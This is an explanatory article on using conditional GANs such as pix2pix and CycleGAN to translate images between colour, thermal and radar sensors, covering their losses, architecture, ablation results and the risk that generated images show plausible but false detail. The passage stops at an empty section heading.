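# Translating images between sensors with conditional GANs, and the risk of invented detail

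## What does it mean to translate an image from one sensor into another?

Image translation means using an image of a scene in one form to produce an image of the same scene in another. For example, a program might take a colour photograph of a street and return a picture that looks like the output of a thermal camera pointed at the same street. A well-known tool for this is the conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other on example images. Researchers have used conditional GANs and newer generators to turn colour into thermal, thermal into colour, and radar into something like an aerial photograph. The results often look convincing, but they can show things that were not there or leave out things that were, and a viewer may have no way to tell.

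### Three kinds of measurement

A camera image is a grid of measurements, and different sensors measure different things. An ordinary colour camera records reflected light, which outdoors in daytime is sunlight. A photograph mostly shows how much of that light each surface reflects, and this varies widely. According to NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?*, snow reflects up to 90 per cent of incoming solar radiation and the ocean about 6 per cent.

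A thermal camera records infrared radiation that surfaces themselves emit, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, about twenty times longer than visible light. How strongly a surface emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a property of the material. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this radiation becomes a picture. The detector turns the radiation into a voltage, and calibration against a known source relates that voltage to an amount of radiation. A correction accounts for the air between the surface and the camera, and a formula that includes the emissivity converts the result into a temperature. A lookup table or colour scale then turns temperatures into brightness or colour on a screen.

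A radiometric image records the calibrated temperature of each pixel. An ordinary thermal image records only brightness, so a white patch probably marks something hotter than its surroundings, but the viewer cannot tell how hot. This matters because translation networks learn mostly from ordinary thermal images. In *ThermalGen*, for example, Xiao, Nayak and colleagues (2025) gathered more than ten colour-thermal datasets to train a translator and scaled the thermal images to 8 bits, which left 256 levels of grey and no temperature values.

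Radar illuminates the ground with its own microwave pulses and records the strength and delay of the echoes. According to NASA's *Get to Know SAR*, these depend mainly on the roughness of the ground, its electrical properties and its distance. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along a flight path, which gives a small antenna the resolution of a much larger one. In NASA's example, a 10-metre antenna at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres has a beam 10 kilometres wide at the ground, but processing can improve the resolution to about 5 metres. SAR works through cloud and at night.

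### Translation and paired data

Image translation is usually defined as turning one possible representation of a scene into another, given enough training data. The definition comes from *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the widely used pix2pix software. The paper compares the task to expressing the same concept in English or French. Its examples include turning maps into aerial photographs, day into night, and thermal images into colour photographs.

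The comparison with languages is imperfect. A good French translation of an English sentence keeps nearly all of its content, but a colour photograph and a thermal image mostly share outlines, and each holds measurements that the other lacks. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) state that no one-to-one mapping exists between colour and infrared appearance. An engine's heat, or the warmth a wall has kept from earlier in the day, may leave no trace in the colour photograph.

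To learn a translation, a network normally needs paired data, meaning images of the same scene from both sensors, aligned pixel by pixel. Two cameras side by side have slightly different views, so alignment takes special hardware or a lot of cleanup. KAIST, a pedestrian dataset of 95,000 images from South Korea, was recorded with a beam splitter, which sends one view to both cameras. Eker and colleagues instead cleaned up five existing drone datasets. Their software looked for matching points in the two images, estimated how to shift and stretch one onto the other, and threw out pairs that matched badly. People then checked the object labels by hand. The largest dataset ended up with 23,529 pairs, and one of the smaller ones with 223.

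Eker and colleagues report that most of the rejected pairs involved colour images taken in low light, where the software could not find enough matching points. The remaining pairs will therefore tend to over-represent daylight, which is a problem because people most want a thermal camera in the dark.

Paired images can also show the same place at different times. Several of the datasets that Xiao and colleagues used match a satellite's colour photograph with a thermal image recorded from the air, in some cases at night. Training then treats any movement or cooling between the two recordings as a fact about the scene.

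One reason to translate images between sensors is money, because detailed heat sensors are still expensive even though coarse ones have become cheap. *TaFall* (2026), a project on detecting falls with cheap heat sensors, puts an 80 × 62 pixel thermal array at 10 US dollars and an entry-level 320 × 240 module at around 500. In *3M-TI*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attached a thermal module costing under 100 dollars to a smartphone. The phone's main camera had 4096 × 3072 pixels, more than a thousand times as many as the module's 96 × 96. If software could produce a good thermal image from the camera that everyone already carries, it would save a fire service or a carmaker a lot of money.

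Another reason to translate images is that some kinds are scarce. Training a program to find cars or people in thermal images takes thousands of labelled examples, and thermal images are far less plentiful than colour ones. Translation offers a way to turn labelled colour images into thermal ones and keep the labels.

The third reason is to translate in the opposite direction, turning thermal and radar images, which are hard to read, into something like photographs. Small thermal sensors give blurry pictures, and *On RGB-TIR Stereo Calibration under Extreme Resolution Asymmetry* (2026) also reports low contrast and high noise. In radar images, which are even stranger, calm water comes out black because the pulse bounces away from the antenna, and mountaintops appear to tip towards the sensor. NASA offers rules of thumb for interpreting such images, but a viewer given a picture in ordinary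 colours wouldn't need to learn them.

### Two networks in competition

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings. To train one, researchers feed it examples, compute a loss (a number that measures how bad the output is) and repeatedly nudge the settings to lower it. With paired data, the obvious loss is the average difference between the generated pixels and the true ones, but used alone, it tends to produce blurry pictures.

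A GAN adds a second network to the training. The first network, the generator, produces the translated image. The second, the discriminator, receives real target images and generated ones and learns to tell them apart. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real, so each network's progress makes the other's task harder. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the input image. The discriminator then classifies a pair, such as a photograph and a thermal image, as real or generated, so it should reject a realistic thermal image that shows a different street from the photograph.

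Neither network has access to the scene itself. If the discriminator accepts a pair, this shows at most that a thermal image like this one could plausibly go with a photograph like this one, not that the pair accurately shows the scene as it was that day.

### Invented detail

A photograph of a parked car could look the same whether the car has stood there all night or the driver switched off the engine two minutes ago. A thermal camera would show a dark bonnet in the first case and a bright one in the second. A network that learned to translate photographs into thermal images from street scenes full of recently driven cars would draw the bonnet bright even if the engine were cold.

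The generated image looks like a real thermal image, with crisp edges and a glow where an engine would be, but the glow is false for this car. Invented detail is content that looks plausible in the generated image but is untrue of the scene. The term also covers removals. If the generated image replaces a pedestrian with clean pavement, that pavement is invented detail.

Researchers have called invented detail "hallucination" since the beginning. Isola and colleagues used the word for their own results in 2016, when they trained a network to turn street photographs into maps of labelled regions. The maps resembled the correct ones at a glance but contained many small objects that did not exist.

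Other faults are less likely to mislead, because a viewer can usually see that they make the picture worse and will trust it less. The network might have drawn the bonnet as a mid-grey blur, halfway between warm and cold. It might also have covered the metal with random speckle (noise) or a checkerboard pattern (a visible artefact).

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*. They study the reconstruction of photographs from blurred or partly masked versions, and they do not automatically count blur, missing texture or small pixel errors as hallucination. They divide hallucinations into two types. Type I errors, such as the checkerboard, are artefacts that a viewer can often spot from the output alone. Type II errors, such as the warm engine, look reasonable in isolation but conflict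 with the true image, so finding them requires comparing the two images.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, includes a real medical example of Type II. It shows a CT scan that an AI model had sharpened from a low-resolution version. The model had added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features, which became evident only when the scan was compared with a reference scan made from complete data.

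Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". Granstedt and colleagues use the word only for plausible errors, which excludes most Type I errors. *Hallucination Score* (2025), which deals with enlarging low-resolution photographs, instead counts a detail as a hallucination when it could not fit the input image, or to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous. A detail that seems in place scores low even if it is false, so the warm engine would hardly count. This seems reasonable for enlarging a holiday snapshot, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the car has been driven. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) accept that the boundary depends on what a given application can tolerate.

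The narrower medical usage best fits translation between sensors, because people turn to a second sensor for facts that the first one missed. "Invented detail" here therefore means Type II. Granstedt and colleagues warn that hallucinations must be expected when the physics of the two kinds of image differ vastly, and they advise against using generative models in such cases. This applies to PET scans, which record a radioactive tracer, and CT scans, which record the absorption of X-rays. Reflected light and emitted heat seem to be another such pair.

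### Three uses, three kinds of risk

The harm from the invented warm engine depends on how the image is used. Granstedt and colleagues classify a hallucination as benign or impactful by its effect on the task, so the same error can be either.

Somebody may use the translated image as training data for another model. Eker and colleagues translated colour images from drones into infrared, trained vehicle detectors on the results, and tested the detectors on real infrared images. On two datasets not used to train the translators, the detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) rose from 50.8 to 60.1 and from 25.6 to 38.4, compared with detectors trained only on real infrared images from other datasets. The best translator was a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Real infrared images from the target datasets still worked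 better than generated ones. One engine wrongly shown as warm hardly matters for training, because the label "vehicle" is still correct and some real cars have warm engines. A consistent error would be worse, since a detector trained only on warm cars might miss cold ones, but a test on real images can reveal this.

Or the program may show the picture to a person. Each image then matters on its own, and nothing in it alerts the viewer to a Type II error. Isola and colleagues tested some of their results by showing volunteers a real and a generated image for one second each and asking which was fake. Aerial photographs generated from maps fooled them in 18.9 per cent of trials. This test suits graphics, where plausibility is often the whole aim, but not a firefighter looking for a casualty. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that sharp contrast may be enough to find the source of a fire,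 while locating a person with flames and water in view may take high thermal sensitivity. A thermal image generated from a colour photograph can have high contrast, but it has no thermal sensitivity.

The third use takes a measurement or an alarm from the generated image. An early example is *Predicting Rapid Fire Growth (Flashover) Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yun, Bustos and Lu, 2018), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Flashover is the sudden spread of a fire under intense heat, and it kills firefighters. Hand-held thermal cameras occupy one hand, and fire departments could not afford one for everybody, so the team trained a conditional GAN on 30 pairs of frames to turn ordinary colour video into thermal images. They then tracked the number of pixels of each colour in the output, where red stood for 300 to 500 °F and yellow for 200 to 300 °F, and reported predicting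 a flashover from the changes as early as 55 seconds ahead. After training, the method used no heat sensor, so the temperatures were read from colours that the GAN had generated.

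## How does a conditional GAN learn the translation?

Pix2pix, which Isola and colleagues published in 2016, is still the clearest example of how a conditional GAN learns, because later methods kept many of its parts. Although old for the field, the method is still used. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) begins its account of image translation with it, and Eker and colleagues included GANs in their 2026 comparison of translators for drone images, alongside diffusion models and plain greyscale conversion.

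Isola and colleagues used the same networks and losses for every task and changed only the training images. Translating colour photographs into thermal images therefore requires little more than aligned pairs of the two. Training on only 400 pictures of building fronts took less than two hours on a single graphics card.

### The adversarial loss and the L1 loss

Call the colour photograph $x$ and the true thermal image of the same scene $y$. The generator $G$ takes the photograph together with some random numbers $z$, whose purpose is to let it give different answers to the same photograph, and produces an image $\hat{y}=G(x,z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a pair of images and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair is real. The conditional adversarial loss is

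$$\mathcal{L}_{cGAN}(G,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,\hat{y})\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training examples. The left-hand term rises when the discriminator gives real pairs a number near 1, and the right-hand term rises when it gives generated pairs a number near 0. A discriminator that gives a real pair 0.9 and a generated pair 0.2 reaches a total of about −0.33. A perfect one would reach 0, and one that always answered 0.5 would get −1.39.

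Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this total and the generator to lower it. The generator appears only in the right-hand term, so it can lower the total only by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

Nothing in the formula compares the generated image with the true image of that particular scene. The L1 loss makes that comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert_1\big]$$

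The L1 loss is the absolute difference between each true pixel and the generated one, averaged over the image. It measures only the brightness error at each pixel, not whether the result looks like a thermal image. A bonnet that is evenly 20 grey levels too dark gives the same loss as one covered in speckle that is 20 levels too dark in some places and 20 too bright in others.

Pix2pix adds the two together:

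$$\text{total loss}=\mathcal{L}_{cGAN}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{L1}$$

Training changes the generator's settings to lower this total and the discriminator's settings to raise it.

With a weight of 100, the L1 loss can be much larger than the adversarial part of the generator's loss. Pixel values in the software run from −1 to 1, so an image that is wrong by 5 per cent of that range on average has an L1 loss of 0.1, which the weight turns into 10. The adversarial part is about 0.7 when the discriminator rates the image as equally likely to be real or generated. But the L1 loss mostly determines the broad areas of light and dark. Once those are roughly right, small changes to edges and texture hardly alter it, so the discriminator has more influence on them.

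### One step of training

Each training step usually starts with one pair from the training set. The generator receives the photograph and produces a thermal image, which is little more than noise at the start of training.

The program trains the discriminator next. It gives the discriminator the photograph with the true thermal image, for which the correct answer is 1, and then the photograph with the generated one, for which the correct answer is 0. It averages the two errors and uses a standard procedure called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each of the discriminator's settings would alter that average. It then moves each of those settings slightly in the direction that reduces the average, while keeping the generator's settings fixed.

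Then the program updates the generator. The slightly improved discriminator scores the photograph and the generated image again, and this time the program computes the error as if the correct answer were 1. Backpropagation carries the error back through the discriminator to the generated pixels, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the discriminator's score. The L1 loss shows which change would bring each pixel closer to its true value. The program combines the two and continues backpropagation into the generator, changing only the generator's settings.

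Isola and colleagues made two adjustments to this scheme that help the generator when the discriminator easily detects its images. With the adversarial loss as written above, the generator would learn almost nothing in that case, because if the discriminator gives an image 0.01, the correction passed back to the generator is proportional to 0.01. The usual remedy, which pix2pix follows, is to train the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead, which makes the correction proportional to 0.99. They also halved the discriminator's loss, which slows its learning relative to the generator's.

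For their street scenes, Isola and colleagues trained on 2,975 image pairs 200 times each, or about 595,000 steps. After training, a user needs only the generator to translate a new photograph. Translation doesn't use the discriminator, which learned to detect implausible images, or the L1 loss, because there is no true image to compare with.

### An image's path through the U-Net

The generator in pix2pix is a U-Net built from convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a map, which might be bright wherever the image has a vertical edge. A layer applies many such grids and produces a stack of maps. If the grids move two pixels at a time (a "stride" of 2), each map has half the height and width of the layer's input.

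A photograph of 256 × 256 pixels enters the network as three maps, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer turns them into 64 maps of 128 × 128. The next produces 128 maps of 64 × 64, and the next 256 maps of 32 × 32. After eight layers, the picture has shrunk to a single point with 512 values. Another eight layers enlarge it step by step into a 256 × 256 thermal image.

The first half of this path would have to reduce the photograph's 196,608 numbers to 512, and the second half would have only those 512 to work with. They may be enough to record that the scene is a street with cars on the left, but they can't hold the exact position of every kerb, window frame and bonnet edge.

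Skip connections let this detail bypass the middle. The program copies the maps from each layer on the way down and appends them to the maps of the same size on the way up. At 128 × 128, for instance, the last enlarging layer receives 64 maps from the layer before it and 64 copied from the first shrinking layer. The copied maps alone hold more than a million numbers, and they include the outlines of the photograph almost pixel for pixel. The generator can then combine information that requires a wide view, such as that a region is a car, with precise detail, such as the edge of the bonnet.

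Skip connections carry only what the photograph contains, including its outlines. This suits colour and thermal images, which mostly share outlines. It also explains why a generated thermal image lines up neatly with the photograph, whether or not its brightness is right.

### A discriminator that looks at patches

The discriminator in pix2pix, called a PatchGAN, scores many patches of an image instead of giving the whole image a single score. Affine Layer's *Image-to-Image Translation in Tensorflow*, a guide to one reimplementation, describes the output for a 256 × 256 image as a 30 × 30 grid of numbers, each rating how believable one 70 × 70 pixel patch is. The program then averages the 900 ratings.

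The figure of 70 follows from the layers. The discriminator has five, all with grids of 4 × 4 weights, and their strides are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. To find how much of the image affects one verdict, start from a single number in the output and count back. If a stretch of $r$ neighbouring values matters at one layer's output, the stretch that matters at its input is

$$(r-1)\times\text{stride}+4$$

because each further value shifts the grid by one stride, and the grid itself is four wide.

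| Layer, from the output back | Stride | Calculation | Width that affects one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 + 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1 | (4 − 1) × 1 + 4 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | (7 − 1) × 2 + 4 | 16 |
| Second | 2 | (16 − 1) × 2 + 4 | 34 |
| First | 2 | (34 − 1) × 2 + 4 | 70 |

Teaching slides from the University of Michigan give a formula that works forwards from the image instead. It produces 4, 10, 22, 46 and, again, 70.

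The three strides of 2 multiply to 8, so neighbouring patches lie 8 pixels apart and overlap heavily. A pixel well inside the image belongs to at least 64 patches, so the discriminator judges the texture there many times, in slightly different surroundings. The discriminator has only about 2.8 million parameters, against some 54 million in the generator, and it works on images of any size without changes.

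The discriminator judges only a small area at a time, since a 70 × 70 patch covers about 7 per cent of a 256 × 256 image. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020), a survey, points out that a patch-wise discriminator assumes that distant pixels are independent, so translation is mostly a change of style or texture. In a thermal street scene, the discriminator can penalise a bonnet with the wrong kind of edge, but it cannot detect the mismatch between a hot bonnet and a cold exhaust pipe 100 pixels away. The generator receives the whole photograph, and the L1 loss covers the whole image, but neither directly rewards consistency between distant parts of the scene.

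### Removing the parts one at a time

Isola and colleagues ran an ablation, training versions of pix2pix with parts removed to find out which ones matter. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with hand-drawn label maps that mark each pixel as road, car, person and so on. The networks had to turn the label maps into photographs.

Many different photographs fit the same label map, since the map does not record whether a car is red or blue. Comparing a generated photograph with the original pixel by pixel would therefore give good results low scores. Isola and colleagues instead ran each generated photograph through a separate network, trained on real photographs to recognise roads, cars and people, and counted the pixels where its labels matched the map given to the generator.

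Per-pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that are correct. Per-class accuracy calculates this share for each kind of object and averages the results, so accuracy on people counts as much as accuracy on road.

| Training loss | Per-pixel accuracy | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| GAN only, discriminator does not see the input | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Conditional GAN only | 0.57 | 0.22 |
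| L1 and GAN | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| L1 and conditional GAN | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The L1 loss alone produced blurry streets in which the recogniser could identify fewer than half of the pixels. The result was worst when the discriminator was not given the label map. It could then judge only realism, and the generator produced nearly the same street for every map. Giving the discriminator the map raised the recogniser's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.57.

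With the L1 loss in place, though, the same change raised it only from 0.64 to 0.66. The L1 loss already ties each output to its own scene, so giving the discriminator the input adds less. In *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got better results with a discriminator that was not given the input, and they used this version in all their models. The name "conditional GAN" therefore emphasizes a part of the method that may matter little once the L1 loss is present.

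Differences as small as 0.02 deserve caution. The standard combination of U-Net, L1 loss and conditional GAN scored 0.66 the first time, but 0.55 when it was included again in the comparison of generators. Isola and colleagues attribute the gap to a different number of images per training step and to random variation between runs.

In that comparison, the skip connections had a large effect. With the L1 and adversarial losses combined, a generator with the same layers but no skip connections scored 0.29, about half the U-Net's 0.55. With the L1 loss alone, the plain generator scored 0.35 and the U-Net 0.48, so adding the adversarial loss helped the U-Net but made the plain generator worse.

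The patch size also affected the score. A discriminator that assessed single pixels scored 0.39. It made the colours livelier but did not sharpen the images, as expected when each pixel is assessed alone. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels scored 0.65 and gave sharp images with a visible tiling pattern, while patches of 70 × 70 scored 0.66 with less tiling. A patch of 286 × 286, which covers the whole image, scored only 0.42. Isola and colleagues suggest that this larger discriminator is harder to train, so the result does not prove that larger patches are useless.

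All of these numbers measure whether another network can recognise the right kinds of object in the right places, not whether the picture matches the street. A generated car can have the wrong colour, make and number plate without lowering the score. Small objects barely affect the per-pixel figure, because a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills only 1.5 per cent of the image. The per-class figure gives pedestrians more weight, but the recogniser scored only 0.26 on real photographs, which leaves little room to tell a good translation from a mediocre one. For thermal images, the score wouldn't measure the most important information, temperature, since a recogniser can identify a car whether its engine is hot or cold.

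### What viewers believed

Isola and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit viewers for their test of whether people could tell real images from generated ones. Viewers saw each image for one second but had no time limit for answering. About 50 people judged each method. Each person did ten practice trials with feedback, followed by 40 that counted.

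People mistook the aerial photographs that pix2pix generated from maps for real ones 18.9 per cent of the time. If they could not tell the two apart, they would be wrong half the time. For a generator trained with the L1 loss alone, the rate was only 0.8 per cent, so nearly all of pix2pix's success in fooling people came from the adversarial loss.

In the opposite direction, from aerial photographs to maps, pix2pix fooled people in only 6.1 per cent of trials, which was not clearly better than the 2.8 per cent for L1 alone. Isola and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that small errors are easier to see in maps, which have straight lines and rigid shapes, than in aerial photographs, which are messier. If they are right, how easily people are fooled depends on the kind of image as well as on the network. Errors might well be hard to see in thermal images too, because the shading is soft and the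 textures are unfamiliar.

The rate also varies with the test conditions. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on aerial photographs generated from maps, using their own training set-up and different viewers, and a version of pix2pix fooled people in 27.9 per cent of trials.

### Why one photograph gives one answer

In principle, the random numbers $z$ could let the generator draw a parked car's bonnet bright for some values and dark for others, since the engine may be warm or cold. But Isola and colleagues found in early experiments that the generator learned to ignore $z$, so they removed it. They used dropout instead, which sets a random half of the values in a few layers to zero, and kept it on after training, but the output still hardly varied.

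Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, measured how much pix2pix's outputs vary for the same input. They added noise to pix2pix again, trained it on Cityscapes, and generated 20 photographs from each of 300 label maps. They compared photographs using a standard measure of how different two images look, which is 0 for identical images. On average, two outputs from the same label map differed by 0.004, compared with 0.559 for two random real photographs.

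Their explanation is that the L1 loss penalises variety. Suppose that seven in ten cars like the one in the photograph have a warm bonnet, which a thermal camera records at brightness 200, and three in ten have a cold one, at brightness 60. A generator that used its noise to draw warm bonnets seven times in ten would reproduce the true proportions, but it would disagree with the true image in 42 per cent of cases, by 140 levels each time, for an average error of about 59. A generator that ignored its noise and always drew a warm bonnet would be wrong in only 30 per cent of cases, for an average error of 42, so its L1 loss would be lower.

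The adversarial loss pushes the generator in the opposite direction. If generated bonnets are always warm, the discriminator can learn that cold bonnets appear only in real images. The two losses therefore have different ideal solutions. Lee and colleagues prove that no generator can be optimal for both the adversarial loss and squared error, which is closely related to L1, whenever an input has more than one possible true image. They treat the L1 loss separately in an appendix. The proof is about the best possible generators, so it does not establish what training with both losses will produce, but the measured 0.004 suggests that the L1 loss almost completely outweighs the adversarial loss.

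The training data make the problem worse because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they usually contain only one true image for each input, even where several would be plausible. The discriminator is never given the same photograph paired with both a warm bonnet and a cold one, so it can learn that both occur only from similar photographs.

BicycleGAN, a method by Zhu and colleagues, restores some of the variety by adding a third network, an encoder. In one part of the training, the encoder compresses the true image into eight numbers, and the generator rebuilds the image from the input and those numbers, so the numbers come to represent whatever the input leaves open. In another part, the generator receives eight random numbers and the encoder has to recover them from the finished image, which is impossible if the generator has not used them. For aerial photographs generated from maps, the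 average difference between outputs for the same map rose from 0.013 with plain noise to 0.110. The average for random pairs of real photographs was 0.262. Viewers also mistook the outputs for real photographs more often, in 34.3 per cent of trials.

Lee and colleagues still compared outputs with the true image, but they used the average of many outputs for the same input, so individual outputs could differ. In one version, the difference between outputs reached 0.519, close to the figure for real photographs, and viewers found the results more realistic than those of pix2pix with noise.

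The L1 loss is probably not the only reason the outputs vary so little. One variant that Zhu and colleagues tested without it still produced the same image about 15 per cent of the time, regardless of the input. GANs that take no input image can also collapse onto a few outputs. Whatever the cause, running pix2pix several times on the same photograph gives nearly the same thermal image each time, and this agreement is not evidence that the image is right.

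### Pix2pixHD and CycleGAN

The best-known successors to pix2pix each removed one of its limits, and pix2pixHD removed the limit on image size. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried pix2pix on large images and found the training unstable and the results poor. Their method first trains a generator at 1024 × 512 pixels, then attaches a second network that raises the output to 2048 × 1024. Three discriminators with the same structure examine the image at full, half and quarter size. At quarter size, a patch with the same number of pixels covers four times as much of the original image's width, so that discriminator can judge larger shapes. With only one discriminator, repeated patterns often appeared in the generated images.

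Pix2pixHD also replaces the L1 loss on pixels with a loss that penalises differences between the discriminators' internal values for the generated image and those for the true one. Given unlimited time to choose, people preferred its street scenes to those of pix2pix in 93.8 per cent of comparisons. Wang and colleagues used a stronger recogniser than Isola's team, and it labelled 83.8 per cent of the generated pixels correctly, against 84.3 per cent for real photographs. The generated streets scored almost as well as real ones, even though the network had made up their paintwork, shop fronts and foliage.

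The other limit was the need for paired data. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced, learns from one pile of photographs and another pile of, say, thermal images that show different places. It trains two generators, $G$ from photograph to thermal image and $F$ from thermal image to photograph, each with its own PatchGAN. These discriminators see only the output, so they can reward realism but cannot tie a thermal image to a particular photograph. For that CycleGAN relies on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an image and then translating it back should return the original:

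$$F(G(x))\approx x\quad\text{and}\quad G(F(y))\approx y$$

The cycle consistency loss is the average absolute difference between each original and its returned version, and it has a weight of 10 in the total loss. Saxena and Teli (2021), in *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that CycleGAN took little else from pix2pix and has no U-Net, no skip connections and no discriminator that sees the input. Like pix2pix's generator, CycleGAN's usual generator ignores random noise, as *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports.

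Because paired images from two sensors are hard to collect, CycleGAN, which trains without them, became popular for this work. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) still calls it "a foundational approach" for turning visible images into infrared ones. Training without pairs loses some accuracy. On the Cityscapes test, CycleGAN reached a per-pixel accuracy of 0.52, while pix2pix, trained on pairs in the same study, reached 0.71. At 512 × 512 pixels, however, aerial photographs from CycleGAN fooled viewers in 37.5 per cent of trials and those from pix2pix in 33.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

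Zhu and colleagues also report that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it turned photographs into label maps. Cycle consistency does not prevent this, because the swap does not increase the cycle loss if the second generator reverses it. The same weakness applies to translation between colour and thermal images. On a round trip that starts from a photograph, the cycle loss compares only the original photograph with the recovered one, so it does not penalise $G$ for drawing a cold bonnet as warm if $F$ turns it back into the same car.

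## How much of a thermal image can be worked out from a colour photograph?

Two identical parked cars, one just driven and one with a cold engine, look the same in a colour photograph but not in a thermal image. *Text2Thermal* (Qazi, Lall and Mukherjee, 2026) uses nearly the same example to argue that translation from colour to thermal is ill-posed, meaning that the colour image does not determine the thermal one. Translation from thermal to colour has the same problem, since a red car and a blue car at the same temperature look alike in a thermal image.

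Still, a photograph contains some of the necessary information, and the physics shows which parts.

### What sets the brightness of a thermal pixel

The radiation that reaches a thermal camera comes from the surface itself, from the surroundings (by reflection) and from the air in between. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, a study of thermal imaging for finding hidden defects in concrete, gives the total as

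$$W=\varepsilon\tau\sigma T_{\text{object}}^4+(1-\varepsilon)\tau\sigma T_{\text{reflected}}^4+(1-\tau)\sigma T_{\text{air}}^4$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity of the surface (between 0 and 1), $\tau$ is the fraction of radiation that the air lets through, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The formula covers all wavelengths, so it is only approximate for a camera that records 8 to 14 micrometres.

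Suppose both bonnets have an emissivity of 0.9, the surroundings are at 15 °C, and the camera is close enough that the air has a negligible effect. The cold bonnet, also at 15 °C, sends out 391 watts per square metre. The warm one, at 45 °C, sends out 562, or 44 per cent more.

Emissivity can hide a difference this large. If the warm bonnet were bare polished metal with an emissivity of 0.1, it would send out only 410 watts, most of it reflected from the surroundings, and a camera set for a perfect emitter would read it as 18 °C. Hopkins, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *FLAME 3 Dataset* when they photographed controlled fires from drones. They marked out their plots with polished aluminium pizza pans, which emit so little that they stand out against the fire.

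The surface temperature depends on what has happened to the object. Upadhyay and colleagues describe it with a heat balance:

$$C\rho h\,\frac{dT}{dt}=Q_{\text{internal}}+Q_{\text{sun}}+Q_{\text{surroundings}}+Q_{\text{convection}}$$

The left side of the equation is the heat that warms a layer of material with specific heat $C$, density $\rho$ and depth $h$. The right side contains the heat from an internal source such as an engine, the absorbed sunlight, the heat absorbed from the surroundings and the heat exchanged with moving air. The equation gives only the rate at which the temperature changes, so calculating the temperature at six in the evening requires an earlier temperature and the values of all four terms for the hours since. A photograph taken at six shows at most the conditions at that moment.

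The camera then converts the radiation into a shade of grey. *Thermal Image Refinement with Depth Estimation using Recurrent Networks for Monocular ORB-SLAM3* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, explains that non-radiometric cameras rescale the brightness of every frame according to its content, so the pixel values have no consistent physical meaning. If the coldest thing in view is at 5 °C and the hottest at 25 °C, a linear scale draws the 15 °C bonnet at grey level 128 of 255. When an exhaust pipe at 85 °C enters the frame, the bonnet drops to level 32, although its temperature hasn't changed.

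### What a photograph suggests and what it leaves open

| Influence on the pixel | What a colour photograph suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | That this is a person, a car or a roof, with a typical temperature | Whether this one is typical, for example whether the engine has run |
| Emissivity | The material, such as paint, asphalt or bare metal | Coatings and finishes that look alike |
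| Sunlight | Which surfaces are sunlit or shaded now | How long they have been so, and the weather of the past hours |
| Hidden heat | Visible flames, or a chimney in use | A hot pipe behind a wall, or a fire behind smoke |
| Surroundings and air | Open sky, nearby buildings, fog | Their temperatures |
| Display scale | Hot objects that might stretch it | The range that the camera chose for this frame |

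The information in the middle column is enough for a rough thermal image. A network can learn that people are usually brighter than a winter pavement and that sunlit asphalt is brighter than grass. Material is probably the most dependable clue, because it hardly changes from hour to hour. *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers historic buildings and statues, identifies materials from colour images, but it uses their emissivities to correct temperature readings that a thermal camera has already made.

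The right-hand column contains much of what people buy thermal cameras for. Smoke that hides a flame from an ordinary camera blocks much less of the flame's infrared radiation. A thermal camera can detect a patch of wall warmed by something behind it, though it can't see through the wall. Heat can also remain after its source has gone. In a robot simulation by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TRR*, a gripper carries away a hot aluminium shell, and the simulated thermal images still show a warm patch on the support where the shell stood, which a colour photograph wouldn't show.

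### Brightness without temperature

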